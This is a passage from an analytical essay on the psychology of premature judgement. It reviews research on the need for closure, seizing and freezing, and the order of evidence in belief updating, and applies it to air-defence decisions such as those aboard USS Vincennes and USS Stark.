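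Stress may also make people slower to notice that a situation has changed. New York University described an experiment in which participants learned which images came with a shock and which were safe. The next day, some of the safe images came with shocks. Participants under stress showed a weaker physical response to the new danger than the control group did, which suggests they still partly treated those images as safe. They kept to an old belief, as freezing would predict, but it was a reassuring one. A crew with a similar difficulty could be slow to recognise an attack, as Stark's crew was when the Iraqi jet turned towards the ship.

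The effects may depend on whether people think they can cope. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a challenge state, in which a person believes he has the resources to meet a demanding situation, from a threat state, in which the demands seem greater than his resources. The two states differ in cardiovascular responses and in motivation. A well-trained crew might meet an approaching aircraft in a challenge state, so experiments on students in a threat state could overstate how badly such a crew would search.

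### The Need for Closure Scale

If the need for closure is partly a stable trait, a questionnaire should be able to measure it. *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (Webster and Kruglanski, 1994) introduced the Need for Closure Scale for this purpose. The scale covers five aspects of the need. Webster and Kruglanski tested it partly by comparing groups they expected to differ in the need.

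| Aspect | Typical statement by a high scorer |
|---|---|
| Preference for order | I like everything to have its place |
| Preference for predictability | I dislike entering a situation without knowing what to expect |
| Discomfort with ambiguity | I dislike uncertain situations |
| Closed-mindedness | I seldom ask for many opinions before forming my own |
| Decisiveness | I usually see the best solution very quickly |

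Webster and Kruglanski intended the items to measure a single motive, but in 1997 Steven Neuberg and colleagues argued that they did not. The items correlated poorly with one another, the five aspects related differently to other measures, and some aspects did not even correlate positively with each other. Neuberg's group proposed one factor for preference for simple structure, made up of the first four aspects in the table, and a second for decisiveness. They also suggested that decisiveness might correspond to seizing and the preference for structure to freezing.

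Kruglanski and colleagues replied that this link to seizing and freezing was speculation, unsupported by evidence or theory, and dismissed the critique as "psychometric nay-saying". He and various co-authors examined the scale in American, European and South Korean samples in that reply and two other studies in 2002. According to Roets (2007), in *The need for closure concept disclosed*, the results did not settle whether one factor or two fitted better, but decisiveness repeatedly separated from the other four aspects and often correlated negatively with them.

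A total score is hard to interpret if its parts work against each other. A confident officer who usually sees a solution at once could get the same total as an anxious one who cannot bear uncertainty, though they would probably behave differently when a report contradicted them. The dispute also affects the theory, because if deciding quickly and holding stubbornly to a decision have separate sources, some people will commit early and still change their minds easily.

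In 2002 Lucia Mannetti, Kruglanski and their colleagues pointed out that the decisiveness items measure whether a person can decide quickly, whereas the theory concerns whether a person needs to. Someone may long for an answer precisely because they find deciding hard, which would likely explain the negative correlations. Arne Roets and Alain Van Hiel therefore wrote new decisiveness items about the need to decide quickly. They compared the old and new items in an experiment that manipulated the need for closure, and repeated Neuberg's statistical analysis with the new ones. They then used the revised scale to re-examine earlier findings on political attitudes, which the old wording had made ambiguous.

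Roets also suggested that people with a high need for closure may become more aroused while a decision is open, and ran two studies of arousal during decision-making. If he is right, stress and the need for closure can reinforce each other, because the open question is itself stressful and an answer brings relief.

### Motive or limited capacity

Time pressure also limits how much a person can process, so a hasty judgement does not necessarily reflect a desire for closure. An operator who needs 20 seconds for each of six checks can complete only three in one minute, however open-minded he is. Pressure can also make him use that minute less effectively. In *Feeling rushed*, Sussman and Sekuler note that too little time is a common stressor that can disrupt executive function, the abilities people use to control their attention and actions. They report that feeling rushed can affect it even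 without a real time limit.

Limited capacity can explain several findings that look like closed-mindedness. In the 1981 experiment *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior*, participants chose between gambles and could look up information about each. Under time pressure, they filtered the information and processed it faster. When the pressure was high, they spent more of their time on how much they could lose and how likely a loss was. People in a hurry may concentrate on danger simply because they cannot look at everything.

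Experiments on anxiety have the same difficulty. To compare three theories of how anxiety impairs attention and working memory, the small store in which people hold information while using it, Leon and Revelle (1985), in *Effects of Anxiety on Analogical Reasoning*, gave 102 people 100 geometric analogies. Participants worked either in relaxed conditions without a time limit or under a time limit and a threat to their self-esteem. Tohill and Holyoak point out that the hurried participants may have traded accuracy for speed, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. People can make that trade because they want to finish or because the time limit forces them to.

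Four kinds of evidence would help to separate motive from capacity:

- People stop searching although they have time left and an easy check available.
- They close earlier when someone gives them a reason to value a quick answer, but leaves the time limit and the difficulty of the task unchanged.
- They search more when accuracy becomes more important to them, under the same deadline. A motive can give way to a stronger one, but effort cannot add much capacity.
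- They close no earlier when an extra mental task reduces their capacity but gives them no additional reason to want an answer.

Keinan's experiment offers evidence of the first kind, though stressed participants might have lost track of the options they had not yet seen. Kossowska, Bukowski and Czarnek (2014) came closer to the second kind. They gave some students an unspecified time limit and threatened them with an additional task if they exceeded it. Other students had no such limit but read that intelligent people respond quickly without analysing information deeply. Each group had a comparison group that was encouraged to work carefully. All the students did the Stroop task, which involves naming the ink colour of a word, such as "red" printed in blue, while ignoring the word's meaning.

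Across both methods, the hurried students were slightly better at ignoring the words, whereas they should have been worse if pressure only reduced capacity. Conflicting words slowed them by 123 milliseconds, compared with 166 in the careful groups, and they made no more mistakes than those groups did. The result is fragile because this difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two methods. The message about intelligence also came with an instruction to work as fast as possible, so it changed the students' pace as well as their motive. Better concentration on a simple task is not always an advantage in identifying a contact, because an operator who ignores distractions may also ignore a colleague's doubts.

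Kossowska and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In 2008, Roets and colleagues found that noise and time pressure reduced how much information people sampled, which fits a motivational effect, but also impaired performance on easy versions of the task. They concluded that noise and time pressure each affect both motivation and capacity. This weakens the evidence from the many experiments that use noise or a deadline to raise the need for closure, since a change in either motivation or capacity could produce their results.

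In 2013 Bukowski and colleagues separated the effects of an external time limit and a learned preference for quick reasoning in a task about social relations, and found that they led to different errors. When useful information arrived late, the time limit made participants stop reasoning too early and misunderstand the relations. Participants who had learned to value quick reasoning relied more on information that matched what they already believed, and the timing of the useful information affected them less. If the same holds for crews, an operator who is short of time would miss the last cue before the deadline, while one who wants closure would discount a contrary cue whenever it came.

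The evidence so far supports both explanations. A desire for quick answers can change judgement without a deadline, but a deadline also reduces how much people can process, and these experiments do not show how much each contributes when both are present. They mostly tested students on short problems. Trained operators may read a track with so little effort that limited capacity affects them less, and they may be so used to uncertain contacts that they feel less need to resolve them.

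## Experiments on seizing and freezing

If people under pressure seize on the first answer and then freeze on it, the order in which they receive information should change how they judge it. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, tested this prediction and two related ones in three experiments with 200 high-school students and 144 women training as teachers. Some participants worked under time pressure, which should raise the need for closure. Some expected others to evaluate their judgements, which should lower it by giving them more reason to avoid mistakes.

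### Time pressure and the first information

One experiment tested the primacy effect by having participants form an impression of a person from favourable and unfavourable information. Participants relied more on the information that came first when they were under time pressure, and less when they expected to be evaluated.

Another experiment tested ethnic stereotypes, which let people judge someone before learning anything about them as an individual. The trainee teachers, who were of Ashkenazi or Sephardi origin (two of the main Jewish communities in Israel), graded a composition that they believed a pupil from one of these groups had written. The pupil's supposed origin affected their grades more under time pressure and less when they expected to be evaluated themselves. The crew of Vincennes had a similar starting point, because a standing order told them to label every track from Iran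 "unknown assumed enemy", whatever the aircraft did.

Kruglanski and Freund tested anchoring with a method developed by Maya Bar-Hillel, in which participants choose whether a simple event or a combination of events is more likely. If five events each have a 90 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is only 59 per cent, but people tend to start from 90 and adjust downwards too little. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 41 per cent, but people tend to start from 10 and adjust upwards too little. Time pressure generally increased both errors, and expecting to be evaluated reduced them. A general habit of guessing high or low cannot explain this result, because the errors go in opposite directions.

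Limited capacity could explain the effect of the deadline, because adjusting an estimate takes mental work and hurried people can do less of it. The effect of evaluation is harder to explain that way, because expecting to be evaluated gives participants a stronger reason to be right but no more time or ability.

Kruglanski and Freund also predicted that time pressure would affect participants who expected evaluation more than others, probably because people who don't expect evaluation settle on a judgment early even when they have plenty of time. If so, deadlines do the most harm to people who would otherwise be careful.

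Kruglanski describes 1997 work by Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler, who found that an anchor influences an estimate mainly when people see it as relevant. A number about an object's length, for example, has much less influence on estimates of its width. Kruglanski infers that the need for closure should make little difference when the anchor is implausible. By the same reasoning, a hurried operator should be able to dismiss a label that the track's speed obviously rules out, so the danger lies in plausible labels.

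### Less searching and more confidence

A deadline changes both what people want and what they can do, so experiments without one are especially useful. Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996) used tiredness instead in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*. Psychology students played a personnel manager assessing a job applicant, some before or after an ordinary class and others straight after a long final examination. The students who had taken the examination reported more fatigue, and more tired students scored higher on questions about the need for closure.

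Before judging the applicant, each student saw a list of documents, such as references and a personal statement, with the number of pages in each, and chose which to read. The tired students asked for significantly fewer pages. They also showed a stronger primacy effect in their impressions, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable for their judgements. The tired students could therefore still weigh later information when they had a reason to. However, fatigue may not fully explain these results, because some of the students may have wanted to go home after the examination.

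Mayseless and Kruglanski (1987), in *What makes you so sure*, raised the need for closure with instructions alone. Participants had to identify barely visible digits on a tachistoscope, a device that shows an image for a fraction of a second, and could look as many times as they liked. The experimenters told one group that intelligent people form clear-cut opinions, promised another group extra course credit for identifying nine digits out of ten, and gave a control group neither message. The first group looked the fewest times and the group working for credit looked the most. The comparison with the control group shows that valuing a clear opinion reduced searching even when another look took almost no effort.

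In a further experiment, participants saw enlarged photographs, taken from odd angles, of parts of ordinary objects such as a comb or a toothbrush. They listed everything each object might be and then chose the likeliest answer. Those who had read that clear-cut opinions are associated with intelligence listed fewer possibilities than the control group.

Across the experiments, participants with a higher need for closure were also more confident. Kruglanski proposes that people first think of fewer alternatives and therefore feel surer of the one they choose, rather than committing to an answer and then dismissing the alternatives. If so, an operator's confidence would be a poor guide to how much he has checked, because a short search can produce confidence as easily as a thorough one.

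Participants in these experiments may have exaggerated their confidence, since the instructions had linked clear opinions with intelligence. But Kruglanski reports the same rise in confidence in experiments that used time pressure, dull tasks or noise, and these methods gave participants no such reason. Mayseless and Kruglanski also found that new information shifted confidence further when the need for closure was high, whereas freezing should have made those shifts smaller. The participants may not yet have settled on an answer, in which case the result fits seizing.

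The need for closure may affect which questions people ask as well as how many. In a 1988 experiment that Kruglanski describes, he and Mayseless asked participants to find out whether someone had a particular profession, such as architect. Participants with a high need for closure preferred to ask about typical features of an architect, such as creativity and an interest in how things look. Those who wanted to avoid closure preferred to ask about features that separate an architect from, say, a painter, such as mathematical ability.

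A feature can be typical of a category and still be nearly useless as evidence for it. If painters are as creative as architects, creativity has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the two professions. Similarly, an operator who suspects an attack learns little if he asks only whether the aircraft is still approaching, because an airliner on that route would approach too. He would learn more by asking whether it is climbing.

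People can also fail to apply what they learn about one possibility to the others. In a 1998 experiment that Kruglanski summarises, Houghton and Kardes asked participants to estimate the market shares of several companies, then told them that one company had changed its strategy. Market shares must add up to 100 per cent, so a gain for one company means a loss for the others together. Participants who scored high on the Need for Closure Scale were more likely to revise that company's share without adjusting the rest properly. The error was larger with three competitors than with seven. An operator who reasoned this way might hear that a track is climbing and become a little less sure that it is attacking, but no surer that it is an airliner.

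### Keeping whichever answer comes first

The theory holds that the need for closure makes people prefer any answer to none. Testing this requires changing which answer comes first and seeing whether the bias changes with it. Webster did this in 1993, in a series of experiments that Kruglanski recounts.

Webster's participants heard a woman give a speech against student exchange programmes and then estimated her real opinion. People often assume that speakers believe what they say, even after learning that someone else chose their position, a tendency psychologists call the correspondence bias. To raise the need for closure, Webster made some participants eager to finish by telling them they would watch a comedy video next. She told others that they would watch a lecture on multivariate statistics. A control group expected another task much like the first.

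Participants who were looking forward to the comedy showed more of the bias than the control group, and those expecting the lecture showed less. In another experiment, Webster described the task so that participants thought first of the pressures on the speaker. The pattern then reversed, which is what we would expect if people who want to finish keep the first explanation they think of. Webster did not change the time available or the difficulty of the task, so these results are better evidence of a motive than the results of most experiments with deadlines.

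People behave differently when they want a particular answer to be right. In experiments by Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992), participants took a test for an invented enzyme. Those who seemed to have an unhealthy deficiency took longer to accept that their test was complete than those who seemed healthy. In another version, participants who got bad news thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have distorted the result.

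People who received bad news still took evidence into account. In a 1998 experiment, Ditto and other colleagues told participants that unusual blood-sugar levels could produce a false result. Participants with bad news doubted the test when a false result was likely but accepted it when one was improbable. Those with good news rated the test as equally accurate in both cases.

If crews reacted like these participants, they would examine a report of a fighter more critically than one of an airliner. Stark's crew, who expected the Iraqi jet to pass by, fits this pattern better than the crew of Vincennes. But the participants lost nothing by taking longer over an unwelcome test result, whereas a crew that takes longer over an unwelcome report gives a real attacker more time.

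### Before and after an opinion forms

Indifference could produce many of the same results. Someone who does not care about the answer will also read fewer pages, think of fewer possibilities and keep the first explanation. Roets asks whether the need for closure is just a lack of motivation. The best way to tell the two apart is to study people who have not yet formed an opinion. At that stage, people who want an answer should search for one eagerly, while indifferent people should still make little effort.

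Kruglanski, Peri and Zakai (1991) tested this by showing participants a drawing and asking them to pick, from several others by different people, the one that the same person had made. Some participants chose from two drawings and so began with more confidence in their answer than those who chose from four. Everyone could then look up other people's answers. A higher need for closure made participants with little initial confidence search these answers earlier and more extensively, but made confident participants search later and less. Indifference can explain why the confident participants searched less, but not why the unsure ones searched more.

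The persuasion experiments by Kruglanski, Webster and Klem (1993) are the most telling test because seizing and freezing should have opposite effects on the results. Participants acted as jurors in a civil case. Some read a legal analysis that pointed to a verdict, which gave them enough to form a firm opinion, while others received only the facts. All of them then discussed the case with someone who favoured a particular verdict. A noisy printer made it harder for some pairs to concentrate.

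The noise made participants who had the analysis harder to persuade and those without it easier to persuade, which rules out several simpler explanations. If the noise had only drowned out the other person's arguments, everyone should have been harder to persuade, and if it had only stopped participants from thinking of counterarguments, everyone should have been easier to persuade.

A more careful version of the capacity explanation is still possible, though. People who find it hard to think may rely on whichever answer is easiest to reach, which would be their own if they have an opinion and the other person's if they don't. The drawing experiment is evidence against this, because people who only wanted to save effort would have no reason to look up more of other people's answers. The two experiments together make a stronger case for a desire for closure than either does alone.

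The experiments also suggest why the timing of a report could matter aboard a ship. Vincennes's officers received the report of a possible F-14 at 06:50, when some of them had probably not yet decided what the track was. The warning that it might be a commercial aircraft came a minute later, when the air-defence adviser had made up his mind or was about to. This sequence fits seizing followed by freezing, but a single case cannot show whether the adviser would have responded differently if the two reports had come in the opposite order.

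### How secure the effects are

The primacy effect has the most support. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen, 1985) reports three experiments that repeated the test with different methods, and all three confirmed the prediction. In one variation, the need for closure was raised by asking for a single overall impression instead of using a deadline. In later experiments, primacy effects were stronger in tired students and in people who scored high on the Need for Closure Scale.

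When different methods give the same result, the result is less likely to come from a flaw in one of them. But a replication that changes the method is a lenient test. If the replication fails, researchers can blame the new method and keep the theory, and they may never publish the failure. They cannot blame a new method when a replication closely copies the original.

The experiments are also less independent than they may appear, because Kruglanski was an author of every primacy replication he lists in his book. Other groups have contributed more on related effects. For example, Houghton and Kardes studied market shares, and Kossowska and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Jamieson and Zanna among the evidence that a high need for closure makes people rely more on stereotypes.

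There appears to be no large preregistered replication of the primacy, anchoring or persuasion experiments. In a preregistered study, researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they collect data, so they cannot choose whichever analysis happens to work. Most of the research on seizing and freezing predates this practice. Small experiments tend to exaggerate an effect when journals mainly publish those that succeed, and readers cannot tell from the published results how many others failed.

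Kruglanski's account of the main experiments gives the direction of the effects but no averages or effect sizes, so their size is hard to judge. "Significantly fewer pages" could mean one page fewer or half the file, and the difference would matter a great deal to anyone applying the result to a warship.

In a Stroop experiment by Kossowska and colleagues, hurried students were better at ignoring distracting words. The induced need for closure accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in interference that other factors had left unexplained. This figure comes from 98 students from both methods combined, after excluding 11 whose accuracy was below chance, and neither method gave a significant result alone. The experiment measured attention rather than premature commitment, so it offers only indirect support for seizing and freezing.

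An effect can also change direction. In earlier work by Kossowska, people with a high need for closure did better than others on a selective attention task when fresh but worse when tired. Roets similarly studied how the need for closure interacts with the ratio of a person's mental capacity to the task's demands. A crew might therefore benefit from focusing on a single hypothesis early in a watch but suffer from it at the end.

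The evidence gives good reason to believe that a higher need for closure can make people rely more on early information. It is much weaker on how often this happens and how large the effect is. The persuasion experiments test the theory more precisely than the primacy experiments do, but fewer studies support their findings.

### From students to warship crews

Nearly all the participants were students, and they judged personalities, drawings, digits and legal cases. At worst, a mistake meant lost course credit or some embarrassment. The deadlines were mild, and none had to decide whether to kill someone or risk letting others die.

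Higher stakes would not necessarily strengthen the effects. Roets notes that people generally avoid premature decisions and search extensively when a great deal is at stake. An approaching aircraft therefore raises the need for closure because time is short, but also lowers it because people fear a terrible mistake. In most of the experiments, only one of these influences was strong. Kruglanski and Freund's design comes closest to the situation aboard a ship because it combined time pressure with the prospect of evaluation, although a bad evaluation is much less frightening than shooting down an airliner.

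The consequences of delay also differ. Participants who identified digits could look again without penalty, so stopping early was clearly a poor choice. An officer who looks again may lose the chance to stop a missile. If he searches less than a student would, he may simply be responding to that risk. To call his decision premature, a researcher would have to show that he skipped a check that was worth the delay.

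Experience can also make a short search sufficient. A student who has never hired anyone does not know which page of an application matters most, whereas an experienced operator may know that altitude and radar emissions are the most useful information on the console. However, years of practice with the same kind of contact could also give him a ready answer that he seizes on faster than a novice would.

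Results from students need checking with professionals, as research on criminal investigators shows. In *Motivational sources of confirmation bias in criminal investigations*, Ask and Granhag (2005) gave a homicide case to students and experienced police investigators. Participants first read either that the prime suspect had a motive or that someone else might be guilty. This changed how strongly the students believed the suspect was guilty, but the investigators tended to think him guilty either way. The investigators' lower sensitivity to the first information does not mean that they were more open-minded, because they may have brought a first hypothesis of their own from police work.

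Military researchers have tested how the order of evidence affects air-defence officers, but these experiments don't show whether a desire for closure produces the effect. To test that, researchers would have to vary how much the officers value a quick answer while keeping the evidence and the deadline the same. They could then record whether an officer who has already identified a contact still checks its altitude when a colleague questions the identification.

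## How the order of evidence shifts a threat judgement

If trained officers freeze on a first answer, two officers who receive the same cues in opposite orders should disagree, each leaning towards what the first cue suggested. Researchers have tested army intelligence analysts, Patriot missile crews and naval officers for this primacy effect, and found it in some experiments and a recency effect in others. A widely tested model of how people update their beliefs predicts recency when the evidence conflicts.

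### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published their belief-adjustment model in 1992. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the model describes people who receive information one piece at a time and estimate a probability after each piece. They anchor on their current belief and adjust it according to how strongly the new item supports or contradicts it. The adjusted belief becomes the anchor for the next item.

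The size of each adjustment also depends on the belief itself. Let belief in hostility run from 0 (certainly harmless) to 1 (certainly hostile), and let each cue have a strength between 0 and 1. In a simple version of the model, the two kinds of cue work as follows:

after a hostile cue: new belief = old belief + (1 − old belief) × strength

after a harmless cue: new belief = old belief − old belief × strength

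A hostile cue moves belief in an attack part of the way to 1, and a harmless cue moves it part of the way to 0. The same harmless cue therefore lowers the belief more in someone who is nearly sure of an attack than in someone who already doubts it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

Suppose an officer starts with a belief of 0.5 that someone is a threat, then receives one hostile and one harmless cue, each with a strength of 0.6. If the hostile cue comes first, his belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and then falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the harmless cue comes first, his belief falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. In both cases, the last cue affects his final belief more. The table compares these results with those for an officer who freezes, so that the second cue has a strength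 of only 0.2, and with Bayes' rule.

| Treatment of the second cue | Hostile cue first | Harmless cue first | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength (0.6) | 0.5 → 0.8 → 0.32 | 0.5 → 0.2 → 0.68 | Recency |
| Reduced by freezing (0.2) | 0.5 → 0.8 → 0.64 | 0.5 → 0.2 → 0.36 | Primacy |
| Bayes' rule (likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4) | 0.5 → 0.8 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.2 → 0.5 | None |

Under Bayes' rule, the hostile cue multiplies the odds by 4 and the harmless cue divides them by 4, so the two cancel in either order. The model matches Bayes' rule after the first cue but overshoots on the second. From 0.8, Bayes' rule lowers the belief to 0.5, while the model lowers it to 0.32.

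The example also shows that a recency effect does not rule out freezing. An officer who discounted the second cue by a third, to 0.4, would still show slight recency, with final beliefs of 0.48 and 0.52. The two orders give the same final belief when freezing reduces the second cue's strength by three-eighths, to 0.375, and primacy appears only if the reduction is larger.

Ibrahim and Shehata note that the model predicts strong recency when the evidence is mixed and no order effect when all of it points the same way. For example, two hostile cues with strengths of 0.6 and 0.3 raise a belief of 0.5 to 0.86 in either order. The order therefore matters only when a crew has contrary evidence.

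*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested some of these predictions. Participants showed recency when the items of evidence conflicted, and more of it when the items were further apart in value. The worked example follows the same pattern, as halving the strength of both cues reduces the gap between the two final beliefs from 0.36 to 0.09. Recency persisted even among participants given training meant to help them understand the task.

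People may also show recency because they give too little weight to what they believed before. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* examines this with a task in which participants see a series of coloured beads and judge which hidden box they came from. Its model is a version of Bayes' rule that can reduce the weight of the prior odds at every step. Suppose an officer takes the square root of his current odds before applying each new likelihood ratio. With the cues in the table, he would end at 33 per cent if the hostile cue came first and 67 per cent if it came last, almost the same as in the belief-adjustment model.

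In the bead model, overweighting or underweighting every new item equally does not produce an order effect. An officer who is equally cautious about all evidence reaches the same belief whichever order it arrives in. Freezing is a more specific claim than general caution because it requires people to discount an item more when it arrives after they have formed a belief.

### Primacy among intelligence analysts

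*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment from *Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, 1989), in which US Army intelligence analysts were given a realistic battlefield scenario. Working in pairs, the analysts judged which of three routes the enemy would use to attack and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 reports each and gave a new judgement after every round. In each round, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

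The analysts' confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route they had first chosen, although the reports for the two routes were equally strong and should have cancelled out. Teams that disagreed could thus become surer of their opposing answers as they read balanced evidence. At the end, the analysts rated how far each of the 45 reports supported or contradicted their chosen route. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary but gave them less weight than supporting ones. They often called contrary reports neutral, and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception.

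This is a primacy effect in the sense that the first judgement outweighed later evidence. But the experiment did not compare the same reports in two orders, so it is better evidence that beliefs persist than that order matters. The analysts also chose their first hypothesis themselves, and some may have had good reasons, based on experience, to favour one route.

Cheikes and colleagues found a similar bias in a partial replication with 24 employees of a research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Participants judged three explanations for the 1989 gun-turret explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa: a ramming error, a spark from friction, or a device that a sailor had planted. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15 and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. Half also filled in a matrix, rating every item against every explanation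 as they read.

Cheikes and colleagues chose items that favoured the ramming error and the planted device in the first two rounds, and put the evidence against them in the last two. By the researchers' ratings, friction had the best ratio of supporting to contrary evidence by the end. Yet participants without the matrix gave friction an average of 30 points after the first round and 29 after the last. The researchers consider this weak evidence of anchoring, because participants did not share their view of the evidence and gave widely varying answers.

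Evidence of bias was clearer in how participants rated individual items. The more confident participants were in an explanation, the more strongly they tended to think the next round's evidence supported it, with a combined correlation of 0.31. They seldom reversed the meaning of a clear item, and only 14 of 984 ratings had the opposite sign from the researchers' own. Instead, an item that would get a 2 for a favoured explanation might get a 1 or a 0 for another.

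The correlation was weaker among the former analysts (0.23) than among the others (0.47), so experience may reduce the bias without removing it. Part of the correlation may reflect background knowledge rather than bias. Someone who knows about machinery might find a mechanical explanation plausible throughout, and so rate both the explanation and the later evidence for it highly.

### Order effects among air-defence and naval officers

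Intelligence analysts may have hours to read reports, but an air-defence officer has to judge a track as it moves. In the 1990s, Leonard Adelman and his colleagues tested the belief-adjustment model with officers who operated Patriot, a US Army missile system that can shoot down aircraft. The researchers used the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss in Texas so that the officers worked with familiar equipment.

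In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) report that officers sometimes identified an aircraft differently, and took different action against it, when they received the same information in a different order. This happened only under certain conditions, but it shows that order can change engagement decisions as well as numerical ratings.

The Patriot experiments produced both primacy and recency effects. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman concludes from work with individual officers and two-person teams that the effect depends on whether they can explain the latest information away. The early information dominates if they can (primacy), and the latest information dominates if they cannot (recency). The officers may also interpret the same item differently depending on what came before it.

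Suppose an aircraft first follows a safe corridor, a route reserved for friendly aircraft, and then leaves it. If the weather is bad, an officer who thinks the aircraft is friendly may decide that the pilot turned to avoid it. If the sky is clear and nothing else explains the turn, the same officer may start to suspect an attack. He starts with the same belief and sees the same turn in both cases, but only the bad weather gives him a reason to keep that belief.

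Perrin and colleagues (2001) studied experienced US Navy officers in a simulation of a ship's defensive systems. The order of the information significantly affected the officers' threat judgements, and later information had more influence (a recency effect). Perrin's group considered this consistent with a bias but acknowledged that the officers might have been matching events to familiar patterns in which the sequence has meaning.

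A US Army study, *The Influence of Expertise and Decision Environment on Collective Hypothesis Generation* (Leins, Leonard and colleagues, 2018), varied time pressure and the position of the most informative cue. It tested 115 soldiers, some with relevant deployment experience, in groups of three or four. Each group rated the risk in a picture of a military or medical situation. A new cue then appeared every six seconds, up to four in all, and the soldiers could stop the sequence when they wanted to change their rating. The most informative cue came second or third.

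Experienced groups were more likely than inexperienced ones to stop when that cue appeared, but only in the military scenarios. Time pressure did not make either kind of group reassess sooner. The overall share of reassessments made at the right moment fell from 45 per cent without time pressure to 35 per cent with it, mainly because inexperienced groups reassessed too late.

The experiment tested when soldiers revised a rating, not how much weight they gave each cue, so it did not measure primacy or recency. The delay under pressure somewhat resembles freezing, but Leins and colleagues think that inexperienced soldiers did not recognise the important cue. The soldiers' scores on a need-for-closure scale did not correlate with when they reassessed. This counts against the idea that a stable desire for closure explains slow revision, although group averages could hide differences between individuals.

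### What could reconcile primacy and recency

The recency effects count against a simple account in which anyone under pressure freezes on the first cue, but less so if, as the theory holds, freezing begins only after a belief has crystallised. An officer who has said that an aircraft is 80 per cent likely to be hostile may still regard the question as open, whereas Tolcott's analysts had committed to an answer in front of a partner. To test this explanation, researchers would have to know in advance which officers had made up their minds.

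The experiments also differed in how much evidence they used. Cheikes and colleagues point out that Hogarth and Einhorn's experiments varied two critical items and a Patriot experiment used five, while Tolcott's analysts read 45 reports and the participants in Cheikes and colleagues' own study read 60. A new item is hard to overlook when there are only two. After dozens, people may pay less attention to each new one, or may have built a story that can accommodate almost anything. A crew tracking one aircraft for a few minutes is closer to the experiments with few items, while a drone team watching a car for eight hours, as in Kabul, is closer to those with dozens.

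The order effect can also depend on when researchers ask for a judgement. Someone who gives a new probability after every cue must consider what that cue changes, which favours recency. Someone who answers only at the end can form an early impression that influences how they read the rest, which can favour primacy. Most laboratory experiments on need for closure asked for a judgement at the end, so their primacy effects do not directly contradict a recency effect from a step-by-step task. Ships' crews make both kinds of judgement. They may update a label whenever a report comes in, but a captain usually makes one decision about firing.

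What a cue implies may matter more than when it arrives. *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* found that people in a safe setting responded more to good news than to bad news. This difference disappeared when they felt threatened, because they responded more to bad news than before. Firefighters on duty who reported more anxiety also responded more to bad news. An anxious crew might therefore give full weight to a hostile cue even when it comes late. An experiment that always put the hostile cue last would then appear to show a recency effect, and one that always put it first would appear to show a primacy effect.

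These differences also make it risky to infer one bias from another. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* notes that researchers often link primacy to confirmation bias, but that the link rests on a qualitative argument. Someone can look mainly for evidence that supports a belief and still react strongly to a contrary cue they didn't look for.

Recency may sometimes be correct. The calculation with Bayes' rule assumes that the hypothesis stays true or false throughout, which holds for an aircraft's type but not always for its intent. When intent can change, the latest movement is better evidence of present intent than earlier ones, as when an aircraft approaches and then turns away. An officer who gives more weight to that movement may therefore be updating correctly. An order effect is clearly an error only when the judgement is about something that cannot change.

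The studies do not show that trained officers always give early cues too much weight. Primacy is most likely when officers have committed to an answer, have a lot of evidence to interpret and can easily explain the evidence against their answer. Recency is also dangerous because a crew may fire in response to one misleading last-minute report.

The false report that the airliner was descending reached the captain of Vincennes in this way, less than half a minute before he turned the firing key. Under the belief-adjustment model, its direct effect may have been small. If he already put the probability of an attack at 0.9, another hostile cue with a strength of 0.6 would have raised it only to 0.96. A harmless cue of the same strength, such as a clear report that the aircraft was still climbing, would have lowered it to 0.36. These figures are invented, but they show how the false report may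 have done more harm by replacing a true one than by adding to his suspicion.

### Explaining away contrary cues

Explaining away means finding a way to reconcile a hypothesis with a cue that seems to contradict it. An aircraft with no radar emissions may be an attacker with its radar off, and one that climbs may be getting into position to dive. Each explanation is possible, so an officer who considers the cues separately can dismiss one after another and remain as sure as he was at the start.

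The error is to treat a cue as irrelevant because it has a possible explanation. Suppose an officer thinks an aircraft is 75 per cent likely to be hostile (odds of 3 to 1). Three independent contrary cues then arrive in turn. Each has a probability of 0.3 if the aircraft is hostile and 0.8 if it is not, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3/8.

| Contrary cues so far | Belief if he explains each one away | Belief under Bayes' rule |
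|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| One | 75% | 53% |
| Two | 75% | 30% |
| Three | 75% | 14% |

The first explanation looks reasonable, since three in ten attackers would produce that cue. But fewer than three in a hundred attackers would produce all three cues, compared with about half of harmless aircraft. An officer who considers each explanation separately will not notice how unlikely the combination has become.

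Belief in a hypothesis falls much less when one assumption explains several cues than when each cue needs a separate assumption. Suppose intelligence indicates that three attackers in ten imitate airliners, and that those who do always produce all three cues. The probability of seeing the three cues together is then 0.3 if the aircraft is hostile, and the belief that it is hostile falls only to about 64 per cent.

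An enemy who plans to attack along one road may well stage activity on another, so the analysts in Tolcott's experiment had reason to consider deception. But suspecting deception can turn contrary evidence into support, because an apparent move towards the northern road becomes a sign that the real attack will come from the south. If an officer treats every report of a northern attack as a trick, no such report can correct his belief. He therefore needs some evidence of deception besides the report he wants to dismiss.

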